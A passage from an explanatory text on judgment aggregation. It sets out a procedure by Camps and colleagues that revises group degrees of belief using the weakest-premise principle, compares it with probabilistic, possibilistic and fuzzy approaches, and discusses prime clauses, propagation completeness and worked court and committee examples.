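Repeating the lowering step until nothing changes gives the lower revised degrees. These are the highest degrees that never exceed the originals and that the step leaves unchanged. Here are both results for the first court.

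| | Original | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| not-p | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| q | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| not-q | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| t | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| not-t | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The lowered degrees of a proposition and its negation add up to 0.75, but the difference between them is still +0.15 for p and −0.15 for q and t, so the decisions don't change.

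The two procedures always give p the same acceptability when the original degrees are balanced, meaning that the degree of p is 1 minus the degree of not-p. Replacing every number by 1 minus that number swaps maximums and minimums, which is exactly how the two steps differ. So after each step, the lowered degree of p is still 1 minus the raised degree of not-p. The lowered acceptability of p is then (1 − raised not-p) − (1 − raised p). This equals the raised degree of p minus the raised degree of not-p, which is the acceptability of p under the first procedure.

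The two procedures can give different results if some voters leave questions open. With the two panels of ten, the raising procedure convicted the accused. In the lowering procedure, belief in not-p may not exceed belief in not-t, because a man who did not carry out the act is not guilty. Nobody has expressed any belief in either t or not-t, so belief in not-p falls to 0, and belief in not-q does too for the same reason. In the next step p has to fall to the higher of t and not-q, which are now both 0, and q falls to 0 in the same way. Every degree is then 0 and every question is undecided. Camps and colleagues describe the lower revision as fit for a sceptic and the upper one as fit for an easy believer. The upper revision is clearly more useful for courts and elections in which people skip questions, and Camps and colleagues adopt it as their main method.

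The revised degrees in either version are the closest consistent degrees to the votes only if degrees may move in just one direction. In the first court, each version moves some degrees by 0.25. Averaging the raised and lowered degrees gives 0.575 for p and 0.425 for q and t, with 0.425 for the negation of p and 0.575 for the negations of q and t. These averages are balanced, satisfy every inference, lead to the same decisions, and are all within 0.125 of the votes. The revised degrees are therefore better read as a means of reaching decisions than as an estimate of what the group believes.

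### Margins, and what the size of a majority is worth

The first court's three acceptabilities all have an absolute value of 0.15. If the court sets a margin for its decisions, they stay the same as long as the margin is below 0.15. With a margin of 0.15 or more, the court reaches no decisions.

Camps and colleagues compare margins to legal standards of proof. A margin of zero resembles the balance of probabilities used in civil courts, and a margin close to 1 resembles proof beyond reasonable doubt. The comparison is loose because a standard of proof concerns how sure each juror must be, while the margin concerns how many jurors agree. For example, a jury could unanimously think that a man is probably guilty.

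With a margin of zero, each revised degree equals one of the original degrees, and comparing the original degrees by size is enough to determine which one. Changing the original degrees therefore doesn't affect the decisions as long as their order, including any ties, stays the same.

Suppose that in a jury of a thousand, 490 people believe both p and q, 20 believe only p, 11 believe only q, and 479 believe neither. The degrees of p, q and t are then 0.510, 0.501 and 0.490. These degrees and those of the negations come in the same order as in the first court, where p, q and t had degrees of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. The jury therefore reaches the same three decisions, though its acceptabilities are only 0.009 in size. The procedure has to compare degrees across different questions, such as whether q has more or less support than p. This makes sense when the degrees are shares of the same voters,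 but much less sense when they come from different kinds of evidence with no common scale.

Once the margin is above zero, the sizes of the degrees matter as well. A margin of 0.05 does not change the first court's decisions, but it makes the jury undecided about everything. This is useful because small errors in the count could reverse the jury's decisions but not the first court's. If errors change each original degree by at most some amount, no revised degree changes by more than that amount, because minimums and maximums never magnify a change. An acceptability changes by at most twice as much, because it is the difference between two degrees. In the first court, errors of less than 0.075 in every degree cannot reverse any decision. In the jury of a thousand, with no margin, decisions are reversed if five people switch from believing only in the act to believing only in the intention.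 Then p has 0.505 and q has 0.506, so p becomes the weakest of the three majority opinions, and the jury finds that the accused intended the act but did not carry it out, though the verdict is still not guilty.

For some constraints, the group can also decide without considering the negations. It picks a threshold, accepts a proposition if its revised degree is above the threshold, and rejects it if it is below. Camps and colleagues prove that this never breaks the constraints if every clause contains exactly one proposition that is not a negation, as the court's clauses do. In the court, the revised degree of t equals the smaller of the revised degrees of p and q, so t passes the threshold exactly when p and q both do.

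The first court's revised degrees for p, q and t are 0.70, 0.55 and 0.55, so with a threshold of one half it would now convict. When the judges are consistent, this way of deciding amounts to a majority vote on the premises, because the revised degree of t is the smaller of the supports for p and q. The court convicts the accused without weighing the opinions of the 70 percent of judges who think he is not guilty. Raising the threshold to 0.6 acquits him again, but only because q has too little support, and the opinions against guilt still have no effect.

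## Should a conclusion be believed as much as its weakest premise?

The revision procedure relies on the weakest-premise principle. In the larger court, the principle raised the group's belief that the man is guilty from 0.30 to 0.55, although only 30 percent of the judges think he is guilty. A critic will ask what justifies this increase.

### From a Latin maxim to a rule for degrees

Logicians used to teach the principle in Latin as *peiorem semper conclusio sequitur partem*, the conclusion always follows the weaker part. The maxim originally concerned kinds of premise, not degrees of belief. If one premise of a syllogism is negative, for example, so is the conclusion. Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor, held that a necessary truth and a mere fact together prove only a fact.

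Nicholas Rescher applied the idea to degrees in *Plausible Reasoning* (1976). In *Rules for Plausible Reasoning* (1992), Walton says the most basic of Rescher's six rules is that a proposition entailed by mutually consistent propositions is at least as plausible as the least plausible of them. If A and B are consistent, the rule makes "A and B" exactly as plausible as the less plausible of the two. It can't be more plausible, because it entails each of them, and it can't be less plausible, because A and B together entail it.

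Walton justifies the rule by how people argue. Someone who resists a conclusion will attack the weakest premise, and the argument fails if that premise does. But if several separate arguments support the conclusion, a critic has to defeat the strongest, so the conclusion gets the strength of that one. Walton applies this to networks of arguments. If A has plausibility 0.6 and supports B, which has 0.5, and B supports C, which has 0.3, then B rises to 0.6, and then C does too. The procedure of Camps and colleagues is much the same, but it also weighs the arguments against each proposition.

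Camps and colleagues count Rescher's theory among the closest to their own. Rescher starts with degrees that already satisfy the principle, while they start with votes that may violate it. He also assumes, as part of an axiom, that comparing each proposition with its negation gives consistent decisions, which they prove as a theorem.

Walton describes two cases in which the minimum is clearly too high. Suppose there is good evidence that Jones is under five feet tall, and good evidence that Jones is an all-star forward for the Los Angeles Lakers. The two claims are logically consistent, but it is hardly plausible that both are true. Or suppose someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has an even chance of landing heads, but the chance of two heads is one in four.

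Rescher tried to exclude such cases by requiring the propositions to be compatible with certain fundamental facts, but Walton complains that Rescher never says which ones. In the revision procedure, the constraints take the place of these facts. If the group adopts the constraint that nobody under five feet is an all-star forward, the two claims about Jones can't be true together, and the group can't infer anything from the pair. But a constraint can only forbid a combination, not express that it is unlikely, so it doesn't help with the coin, where two heads are possible.

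Walton also points out that many inferences, such as inferring fire from smoke, usually hold but not always. He suggests treating the link between premises and conclusion as one more premise, so premises of 0.8 and 0.6 with a link of 0.4 give the conclusion a value of 0.4. Some expert systems of the 1980s instead multiplied the link's value by that of the weakest premise, which gives 0.24. Camps and colleagues avoid the issue by treating every constraint as certain.

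### What probability guarantees

The votes of consistent judges obey the laws of probability. In the larger court, 30 percent of the judges doubt p and 45 percent doubt q, so at most 75 percent doubt at least one of them. At least 25 percent must then believe both. In general, when a conclusion follows from two premises, the laws of probability guarantee only that its degree of belief is at least the sum of the premises' degrees minus 1.

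At the other extreme, no more than 55 percent of the judges can believe both p and q, because only 55 percent believe q. The weakest-premise principle thus sets the lowest permissible degree of belief in "p and q" equal to its highest possible support. Support would reach 55 percent if everyone who believed q also believed p, but 25 percent of the judges believe q without p, so the actual support is 30 percent.

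The gap widens as the number of premises grows. With ten premises of degree 0.9, the laws of probability allow the conclusion to have probability 0, while the principle gives it 0.9. The revised degrees also cannot be probabilities, since the degrees of a proposition and its negation can add up to more than 1.

One reply is that a revised degree measures the strongest support the group can find for a proposition, not the share of judges who accept it. The revised degree is the highest level at which the proposition either has that much support itself or follows, through one or more of the inferences, from propositions that do. The court can infer t at the level 0.55, because p and q both have at least that much support, but not at any higher level. So a degree of 0.55 for guilt means that the court has an argument for guilt in which at least 55 percent of the judges accept each premise. The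 degrees of a proposition and its negation can also sum to more than 1 without contradiction, since a group can have well-supported arguments on both sides of a question.

This explains what the numbers mean, but not why the group should decide by them. The better defence is that the laws of probability are too weak to solve the problem, because the votes already satisfy them. In the court, those laws require at least 0.25 for t, 0.25 for not-p and 0.40 for not-q, and the votes give 0.30, 0.30 and 0.45. A procedure that only enforced these minimums would leave the votes unchanged, so the majorities would still contradict each other.

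Multiplying the premises' degrees of belief, as one should for independent coin tosses, is a compromise that doesn't work either. It would raise t to 0.385 and not-q to 0.49, but the court would still accept p and q and reject t.

Any rule that gives a conclusion a lower degree than its weakest premise will sometimes lead to inconsistent decisions. Suppose that p and q together imply t, that p, q and not-t each have degree x, and that nobody supports their negations. If two premises of degree x gave their conclusion less than x, then t, not-p and not-q would all end up below x, and the group would accept p, q and not-t, which conflict. Giving the conclusion degree x produces a tie instead. Raising one premise above x shouldn't reduce the support for the conclusion, so a conclusion must get at least the degree of its weakest premise. A group that wants this kind of procedure to make its decisions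 consistent therefore can't easily avoid that principle, even if the principle is a poor guide to how many people believe the conclusion.

### Deliberation and comparison

Camps and colleagues describe the revision as "a quantitative virtual deliberation". They argue that an individual who must give consistent answers already lets some questions influence others, so a group may do the same. The analogy with real deliberation is limited, because nobody changes their mind in the virtual one. In a real deliberation, the judges who believe q but not p might persuade their colleagues or be persuaded by them, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which would happen.

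More importantly, the group decides by comparing its degrees of belief in p and not-p, so a high degree for one does no harm if the other is higher. In the court, the degree for guilt is 0.55 and the degree against is 0.70, so the group rejects guilt. If "two heads" has 0.25 and its negation 0.75, the revision raises the first to 0.50 but leaves the second at 0.75, so the group correctly rejects "two heads". In the lottery, the belief that a particular ticket will win rises to 0.999999, because it follows from all the others losing. The belief that the ticket will lose has the same degree, so the question stays undecided.

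The comparison doesn't always remove the difficulty. Suppose an offence has four conditions instead of two. Twenty-four percent of the judges find the accused guilty, and the other 76 percent doubt exactly one condition each, split evenly at 19 percent per condition. Every condition then has the support of 81 percent, so belief in guilt rises to 0.81. Belief that he is not guilty stays at 0.76, so the court convicts him. A vote on each condition would also convict him, and to acquit him the court would have to reject a condition that 81 percent accept. Even so, it is fair to doubt that a conviction should stand when only 24 percent of the judges think him guilty.

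### Proof in court

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended the minimum as a rule for trials in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), which Camps and colleagues cite in support of their approach. One of his arguments concerns civil cases, where the plaintiff has to prove each element of a claim on the balance of probabilities. Suppose a claim has two independent elements, each with a probability of 0.7. The probability that both are true is 0.49, so the claim is more likely to be false than true, yet a plaintiff who has proved each element normally wins. Cohen concluded that legal proof doesn't follow the ordinary rules of probability, and that a case is as well proved as its least well proved element.

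The legal scholar Kevin Clermont, in *Death of paradox*, resolves the same puzzle with fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth and gives a conjunction the lower degree of its two parts. In *Trial by traditional probability, relative plausibility, or belief function?*, he proposes that a standard of proof tells fact-finders to compare their belief in a finding with their belief in its contradiction, instead of asking whether the finding's probability exceeds one half. This is close to a decision by acceptability. However, in the theory he uses, the two beliefs can add up to less than 1 but never to more, so the lower revised degrees, which add up to 0.75 in the larger court, match his account better than the upper ones.

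The legal practice behind Cohen's argument favours convicting the accused in the larger court, because a majority believes each element. The revision acquits him because it also counts the judges' direct opinions about guilt as evidence against q. In an ordinary trial, the fact-finder has no evidence about liability apart from the evidence about its elements. Cohen's argument therefore supports believing a conclusion as much as its weakest premise, but it does not support inferring back from the verdict to the facts.

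### Possibilistic logic

Possibilistic logic, developed by Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and their colleagues, also uses the minimum. Its degrees of certainty come from ranking possible states of the world by how plausible they are. A proposition is certain to the extent that all the states in which it is false are implausible. "A and B" is false whenever A or B is false, so it follows from the definition that its certainty is the lower of the two. *A Logic of Graded Possibility and Certainty Coping with Partial Inconsistency* (2013) describes this approach as "ordering rather than counting". Shares of voters are counts, so Camps and colleagues can't justify the minimum in the same way, even though their decisions with a margin of zero depend only on the order of the degrees.

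The minimum also suits reasoning in steps, because using a premise twice does not change it. The probability bound subtracts the doubt about that premise each time. *Automated Reasoning Using Possibilistic Logic* (2013) gives an example in which a conclusion's probability is guaranteed to be at least 0.8, but step-by-step inference establishes only 0.6.

The two approaches handle contradiction differently. Possibilistic logic adds statements in order of certainty, stops before the first level that would create a contradiction, and discards the rest. In the larger court, the law comes first, followed by p and not-t at 0.70. Together these imply not-q. At the next level, 0.55, q contradicts this, so q and everything below it are discarded. The remaining statements give p, not-q and not-t, the same findings as the revision procedure.

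But it may also discard opinions unrelated to the conflict. Suppose that 54 percent of the judges also think that the hearing should have been public. Possibilistic logic ignores this opinion because it ranks below q, while the revision accepts it. This is known as the drowning problem. *Argumentative inference in uncertain and inconsistent knowledge bases* (Benferhat, Dubois and Prade 2013, first presented in 1993) illustrates it with a penguin. When the logic resolves the conflict between "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly", it also loses the conclusion that a penguin has wings.

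Their solution is to compare arguments. An argument for a proposition is a minimal consistent set of statements that implies it, and it is as strong as its weakest statement. They accept a proposition if the strongest argument for it is stronger than any argument against it. This is very nearly the decision rule of Camps and colleagues. If the constraints are certain and the other statements are the group's votes, every argument for p corresponds to a prime clause made up of p and the negations of the argument's premises. The degree of p after one step of the revision is therefore the strength of the strongest argument for p. In the court example, one step is enough when the judges are consistent, so the two methods always agree there.

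They can disagree when the revision takes more than one step. Suppose that at least one of p, q and r must be true, that q and r can't both be true, and that many voters leave questions blank. The following figures come from an example that Camps and colleagues discuss, with one vote share changed.

| | Votes | After one step | Fully revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| not-p | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
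| q | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| not-q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| r | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| not-r | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Comparing arguments leads the group to reject p, q and r, though one of them must be true. Benferhat and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce jointly inconsistent conclusions, and accept this as necessary for remaining faithful to conflicting information. The revision then accepts p, which satisfies the constraints. But p gets its 0.40 from not-q and not-r, and not-r got its 0.40 from q, so the argument for p relies on both q and not-q. Camps and colleagues admit that this kind of inference is embarrassing. In such cases, a group can't have both jointly consistent decisions and a consistent argument for each one.

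### Averaging probabilities instead

A group could also accept the objection and keep its probabilities unchanged. In linear pooling, the group's probability for an event is a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every event. The court's original degrees are an example, with equal weights and members whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

Classic theorems support linear pooling when the group assigns a probability to every combination of the events it considers. In that case, the group must use linear pooling if its probability for each event depends only on its members' probabilities for that event and it preserves certain unanimous judgments. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, drop the assumption about combinations. A group might want probabilities for rain and for a rise in interest rates without needing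 one for "rain or a rise in interest rates". They show that the two conditions still require linear pooling for a large class of such restricted sets of events. For a still larger class, the conditions imply only that the group's probability depends on the members' probabilities in the same way for every event.

Independence and respect for unanimity also leave only dictatorships when the group must answer yes or no to closely linked questions. The two results are compatible because a dictatorship is linear pooling with all the weight on one person. If the members' opinions are all 0 or 1, any other weights produce fractions whenever members with positive weight disagree.

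Linear pooling requires the group to have coherent probabilities, but not to turn them into beliefs. The court would report its three fractions and decide whether a probability of 0.30 is enough to convict. This is sensible for a single decision whose possible harms and benefits are known. It is less useful if the court must also publish findings on the act and the intention, because answering yes or no to each question brings back the contradiction.

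Many-valued judgment aggregation lies between the two approaches. Members and the group can both hold propositions to a degree, and the degrees of the premises set a lower bound on the degree of the conclusion. *Many-valued judgment aggregation* (Duddy and Piggins, 2009) compares three such bounds: the minimum of the premises' degrees, their product, and their sum minus 1 (or 0 if that is negative). For a class of linked questions that includes p, q and "p and q", every independent rule that respects unanimity gives some member a veto if the bound is the minimum or the product. The group then gives a proposition degree 0 whenever that member does. If the bound is the sum minus 1, some of these rules give no member a veto. Whether a veto is unavoidable depends on whether two premises with positive degrees can give a lower bound of 0, as two premises of degree one half do under the sum minus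 1.

Duddy and Piggins prove the possibility with an unattractive rule. With that limit, the rule can assign each proposition the median of one half, the highest individual degree and the lowest, so a group whose members answer only yes or no gets one half wherever they disagree. But the simple average also works, because averaging preserves the probability bound.

*Judgment Aggregation with Fuzzy Deontic Logics* (Fermüller) reports that other results are mostly negative. In *Fuzzy-logic-based Judgment Aggregation*, Uhl (2023) studies a logic in which a conjunction has the minimum degree of its parts and a negation has 1 minus the original's degree. Some rules give consistent results for certain questions and patterns of opinion. Under a generalised form of List and Pettit's conditions, however, certain patterns always lead to inconsistency. Moving from yes-or-no answers to degrees therefore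 doesn't by itself let a group avoid the impossibility theorems. If the group adopts the probability bound, it can average the votes on each question separately, but its majorities may still contradict each other. If it adopts the minimum and doesn't want to give anyone a veto, it has to let the votes on one question affect the answer to another.

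## What the procedure guarantees and how the wording of the constraints matters

The revision lets votes on one question change the answer to another, so it may overturn some of a group's majority opinions. Camps and colleagues prove four theorems that limit this effect.

### Decisions that fit the constraints

The most important theorem is that decisions based on the revised degrees satisfy every clause. If the group rejects all but one member of a clause, it accepts the remaining one. This holds at any margin and for any starting degrees, even if voters contradict themselves or leave questions blank.

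The proof uses one clause for two inferences. Suppose the group rejects every member of the clause except p, and let q be the rejected member whose negation has the lowest revised degree. By the clause, p follows from the negations of the rejected members. Not-q is the weakest of these premises, so p has at least the degree of not-q. The clause also allows q to be inferred from not-p and the negations of the remaining members. If not-p had at least the degree of not-q, then all of these premises would, and so would q. But the group rejects q, so q has a lower degree than not-q. Not-p is therefore the weakest premise for q, and q has at least the degree of not-p.

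Now p is at least as high as not-q, and not-p is at most as high as q, so p leads not-p by at least as much as not-q leads q. Since not-q leads q by more than the group's margin, p also leads not-p by more than the margin, and the group accepts p. In the larger court, p, q and t started at 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. After the revision, the court rejects t and accepts p, each by 0.15. Under the clause "t or not-p or not-q", it must then accept not-q by at least 0.15, and it does so by exactly 0.15.

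### Majorities, unanimity and extra support

The revision keeps the majority opinions if, on every question, more than half of the voters believe one side and fewer than half believe the other, and if these majority opinions together satisfy the constraints.

A minority opinion can only get support from other minority opinions. Since the majority opinions satisfy every clause, any clause that contains a minority opinion also contains a majority one. To infer the minority opinion, the group needs the negation of that majority opinion as a premise, and this negation is also a minority opinion. Every inference to a minority opinion therefore has a premise with a degree of belief below one half, so no number of steps can raise a minority opinion to one half. The majority opinions start above one half and never fall.

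If voters leave questions blank, having more supporters than opponents is not enough. Suppose a court under the same law votes as follows.

| | For | Against | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (act) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| q (intention) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| t (guilty) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Accepting p and rejecting q and t would respect the law and follow the larger side on each question. But q and not-t together raise not-p to 0.30, so the revision rejects p. Rejecting p is defensible if the judges who believe q all think the man is not guilty. The law then commits them to not-p, though most of them haven't said so.

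The same reasoning can protect some majority opinions when others conflict. In the court, p can be inferred only from t, and t only with the help of p. If majorities doubt the act and find the man not guilty, p and t can therefore support only each other, and neither can reach one half. Both decisions stand whatever the judges think about intention. Camps and colleagues call a set of opinions protected in this way autarkic.

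Under the unanimity theorem, the group accepts p if every voter believes p and each voter's opinions respect the clauses. An inference can raise a degree to 1 only if all its premises have degree 1, which means that every voter believes all of them. Voters whose opinions respect the clauses then also believe the conclusion, so only propositions that everyone already believed can have a revised degree of 1. Since nobody believes not-p, its degree stays below 1, while the degree of p stays at 1.

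The proviso is necessary because if all the judges believe p, q and not-t, all six revised degrees are 1, so the court reaches no decision.

The procedure respects unanimity, which is an advantage over voting on the premises. In List and Pettit's example, three workers all refused to give up a pay rise for a safety device, but a vote on the three conditions for the sacrifice would have forced them to. The revision raises belief in the sacrifice from 0 to 2/3, because each condition has the support of two workers, but belief against it stays at 1. The workers therefore keep their pay rise without deciding which condition fails.

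However, the theorem covers only a margin of zero. If ten workers face ten conditions and each doubts a different one, belief in the sacrifice reaches 0.9 even though everyone refuses it. A group using a margin of 0.1 or more would leave the matter undecided.

The fourth theorem states that if the degree of p rises while all the others, including that of not-p, stay the same, the acceptability of p does not fall. This needs proof because a chain of inferences might lead from p to not-p, so that extra support for p also strengthens the case against it. Camps and colleagues show that the revised degree of not-p can rise along with the original degree of p only while the two are equal. The revised degree of p then equals them too, so the acceptability of p stays at zero.

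The theorem also applies to not-p, so a loss of support for not-p cannot harm p. A voter who switches from not-p to p and changes no other opinion therefore never hurts p. But voters can't always change just one opinion and stay consistent. A judge who believes the man had the intention and becomes convinced that he committed the act must also find him guilty or stop believing he had the intention. The theorem does not cover such combined changes.

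The guarantee also does not compare one proposition with another, so if a group chooses the option with the highest acceptability, extra support for one option might help a rival more. *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* therefore gives a separate proof that this cannot happen when voters both rank and approve options.

### What the group gives up

The group gives up independence. In the larger court, 55 percent of the judges believe q, and the revision rejects it. Suppose the same 55 percent still believe q, but now everyone believes p, and those who believe q also find the man guilty. The majority opinions are then p, q and t, which are consistent with the law, so the court accepts q even though no judge has changed their mind about it.

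Extra support for one proposition can also cause the procedure to drop another. Suppose 30 percent of a court's judges find the man guilty, 25 percent believe only in the act, 30 percent believe only in the intention, and 15 percent believe in neither. The degrees of p, q and not-t are then 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. These three opinions conflict, so the revision drops p, the weakest. If 10 percent of all the judges then move from believing in neither to believing only in the act, p rises to 0.65 and q becomes the weakest. The court now accepts p, as the fourth theorem leads us to expect, but stops accepting q.

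The agenda matters for the same reason. If the larger court voted only on the act and the intention, no law would link the two questions, and the court would accept both. If the judges also vote on guilt, the court rejects the intention.

Losing independence also exposes the court to tactical voting. In the court where 45 percent of the judges believe both p and q, 30 percent only p, and 25 percent only q, the revision convicts the man, though the last two groups think he is not guilty. If the judges who believe only p pretend to doubt p as well, support for p falls to 0.45. The majority opinions are then not-p, q and not-t, which satisfy the law, so the court acquits him.

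### Courts too small to decide

The revision can also leave every question open, as it did in the original court of three judges. Each judge can hold four consistent combinations of opinions, so the three can vote in 64 ways. Six of these produce contradictory majorities, and the revision leaves every question open in all six.

The result is little better with five judges. For a contradiction, p, q and not-t must each get at least three votes, which makes at least nine in total. No consistent judge can support all three, so five judges can cast at most ten of these votes. Either all three opinions have three votes, or two have three and the other has four. At least two therefore tie for the weakest, and the revision leaves them undecided.

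A court needs at least seven judges for the revision to settle all three questions after a contradiction. If two judges find the man guilty, three believe only in the act and two believe only in the intention, then five judges accept the act (p), five reject guilt (not-t) and four accept the intention (q). The court therefore drops q. Many real courts sit in panels of three or five, where the revision would often detect a contradiction without resolving it.

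Camps and colleagues acknowledge that ties arise more easily after the revision than before it. When an odd number of judges answer every question, the original degrees of belief can't tie on any question, but the revised degrees can. The unanimity theorem rules out ties on questions where all the judges agree.

If the list of clauses contains every prime clause, the group can settle any one undecided question either way and still find consistent answers to the rest. Suppose it could not settle a question in favour of p. The constraints would then forbid p in combination with some of the propositions the group has accepted, so some prime clause would consist of not-p and the negations of accepted propositions. The group would already have rejected every member of that clause except not-p, so it would have accepted not-p and the question would not be undecided. Camps and colleagues prove this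 result for one class of constraints, but the argument works for all of them.

### Why the clauses must be prime

That argument fails if some prime clauses are missing from the list. Logically equivalent lists of clauses can produce different revised degrees of belief, because each clause supplies its own inferences.

Suppose that an office must buy a printer (p) or a scanner (q), as expressed by the clause "p or q". Adding the clause "p or q or r", where r is the proposal to repaint the office, changes nothing logically, since the second clause is true whenever the first is. But the second clause also gives an inference from not-p and not-q to r.

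Half of the staff want only the printer, and half want only the scanner. Ten percent want to repaint, 30 percent don't, and the rest have no opinion. With the first clause alone, the office rejects repainting by 0.30 to 0.10. With both clauses, the disagreement about equipment gives not-p and not-q a degree of 0.5 each, which raises r to 0.5, and the office repaints.

The mistake is to apply the weakest-premise principle to premises that cannot both be true, since the office has to buy one machine or the other. A clause is prime exactly when the premises of each of its inferences can all be true together. If the premises for one member conflict with the constraints, at least one of the other members must be true, so the constraints already imply the clause without that member. Camps and colleagues therefore allow only prime clauses. They also leave out any proposition that the constraints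 settle, since there is nothing to vote on.

### Finding every prime clause

Two lists that express the same constraints can give different results even if they contain only prime clauses. Adding a clause to a list never lowers a revised degree, because the maximum then covers one more inference. So the list of all prime clauses gives the highest revised degrees of any such list. It is called the Blake canonical form, after Archie Blake, who described it in his 1937 dissertation. Camps and colleagues choose it because it is unique and leaves out no legitimate inference.

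Two operations, repeated until neither changes anything, turn any list into the full one:

- Resolution takes a clause containing p and a clause containing not-p, and adds a clause made up of all their other members. It skips the result if this would contain some proposition together with its negation, since such a clause is always true.
- Absorption deletes a clause if another clause on the list is contained in it. For example, "p or q" absorbs "p or q or r".

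Resolution is valid because p is either true or false. If p is false, another member of the first clause must be true, and if p is true, another member of the second clause must be true. In the court example, every possible resolution gives a clause that is always true, such as "t or not-t or not-q", so its three clauses are already the full list.

The example of a sports club shows the effect a missing clause can have. If the club hires a coach and freezes its fees, it will need a sponsor. If it hires a coach and takes a sponsor, it will have to sell its name, because only a large sponsor can pay for a coach. The members vote as follows.

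| Share of members | Hire a coach | Freeze fees | Take a sponsor | Sell the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | yes | yes | no |
| 20% | no | yes | no | no |
| 30% | yes | no | no | no |
| 30% | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Total in favour | 60% | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Every member respects both rules, but majorities want to hire a coach, freeze the fees and keep the name, which the rules together forbid. In clause form, the rules are "no coach, or no freeze, or a sponsor" and "no coach, or no sponsor, or sell the name". Resolution on the sponsor adds a third prime clause, "no coach, or no freeze, or sell the name". Here are the revised degrees with and without the third clause.

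| | Two clauses: for / against | All three clauses: for / against |
|---|---|---|
| Hire a coach | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.70 |
| Freeze fees | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.70 / 0.60 |
| Take a sponsor | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Sell the name | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.60 / 0.70 |

With all three clauses, the club drops the coach, the least popular of the three conflicting proposals. With only two, it decides to freeze the fees and keep the name but leaves the coach undecided, although the two clauses together imply that these decisions rule out a coach. Both clauses are still satisfied because each has two undecided members.

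### When a shorter list is enough

The third clause matters here because the two clauses that produced it share a member, "no coach". Resolving two clauses that have no member in common never changes a revised degree. Suppose one clause contains r, another contains not-r, and they have no member in common. Suppose also that the new clause is used to infer p, a member of the second clause. The premises include everything needed to infer r from the first clause, and r and the remaining premises are enough to infer p from the second. Each inference gives its conclusion at least the degree of its weakest premise, so p already has at least the degree that the new clause would give it.

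If p belongs to both clauses, this route is blocked, because inferring r from the first clause requires assuming not-p. In the club, we can't infer from the rules whether a sponsor is needed without first assuming that there will be a coach. So belief against the coach can only come through the opinions about the sponsor, which are weaker than those about the fees and the name.

Camps and colleagues call a resolution disjoint when the two clauses have no member in common. They prove that a list of prime clauses gives the same revised degrees as the full list if the full list can be derived from it using only disjoint resolution and absorption.

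The same fact appears in research on SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a list of clauses. They rely on unit propagation, which sets the last member of a clause to true once all the others are false. This is the revision step for degrees of 0 and 1. A result in *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) implies that if a resolution lets unit propagation derive a new member, that member appears in both original clauses. *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023) uses the same property to study which clauses a solver gains from learning.

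A proposition has a revised degree of at least 0.6, for example, if and only if unit propagation derives it from the propositions whose original degrees are at least 0.6. A list of prime clauses therefore gives the same revised degrees as the full list if and only if unit propagation on it finds every consequence of any assumptions that are consistent with the constraints. Researchers call such lists propagation complete, and results about them apply directly to the revision.

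The number of clauses that a short list can leave out depends on the constraints. Suppose an offence has ten elements, each of which can be established in two ways. One clause states that the accused is guilty if all ten elements hold, and twenty more state that each way establishes its element. Resolution can replace any element in the first clause with either of the two ways of establishing it. That gives 3 to the power 10, or 59,049, versions of the clause, and 59,069 prime clauses in all. But all the resolutions are disjoint, so the original 21 clauses give the same revised degrees as the full set.

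Suppose that the rules apply only if the court has jurisdiction. Every clause then has the extra member "no jurisdiction", and the list must include all 59,069 clauses. The argument comes from *Bounds on the size of PC and URC formulas* (Kučera and Savický, 2020). Take any prime clause and suppose that the judges reject all its members except "no jurisdiction". The constraints then imply that the court has no jurisdiction. No prime clause contains another, so every other clause has at least one member besides "no jurisdiction" that the judges have not rejected. None of those clauses supports any inference, so only the chosen clause can supply the conclusion.

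Kučera and Savický use this idea to prove that some short lists have only exponentially long propagation-complete equivalents. For these constraints, no choice of clauses makes the revision both quick to compute and faithful to the full list. They also note that checking whether a list is propagation complete is co-NP-complete, so it is very unlikely that any method can check every list quickly.

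The full list of prime clauses can be nearly as long as the list of all possible clauses. With n propositions there are 3ⁿ possible clauses, because each proposition can appear as it is, appear negated, or be absent. According to *On the Structure and the Number of Prime Implicants of 2-CNFs* (2014), the largest possible number of prime implicants lies between the order of 3ⁿ/n and 3ⁿ/√n. Prime implicants are the duals of prime clauses, so the same limits hold for prime clauses.

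Most of the computation goes into finding the clauses for the list, and the revision itself takes little. It needs at most thirty steps for the court's three propositions, and at most 2n(2n − 1) for n propositions. A computer that settles the degrees in order, from highest to lowest, needs to use each inference only once.

For voting rules, Camps and colleagues avoid most of this work by deriving the clauses for any number of options. They would like a way to recognise suitable lists without first generating all the prime clauses. In *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* they did the checks by hand, called them "tedious and rather mechanical", and regretted having no program to do them.

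### Belief drawn from a contradiction

Using only prime clauses stops the group from drawing a conclusion from incompatible premises in a single step, but this can still happen over two steps. In the comparison with possibilistic logic, for example, p drew its support from both q and not-q. The constraints there were "p or q or r" and "not-q or not-r", which also apply if a festival must book at least one of three bands, P, Q and R, and Q and R can't both play. Both clauses are prime, and resolving them gives only clauses that are always true, such as "p or r or not-r", so there are no other prime clauses to add.

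The committee votes only on Q and splits evenly, so q and not-q have degree 0.5 and all the other degrees are 0. In the first step, q raises not-r to 0.5, because booking Q rules out R. In the second step, not-q and not-r raise p to 0.5, because the festival needs a band. The committee then books P, although nobody has voted on P, only because half of the members want Q and the other half don't. The second step is unnecessary, because the decisions after the first step, to reject R and leave P and Q undecided, already satisfy both constraints.

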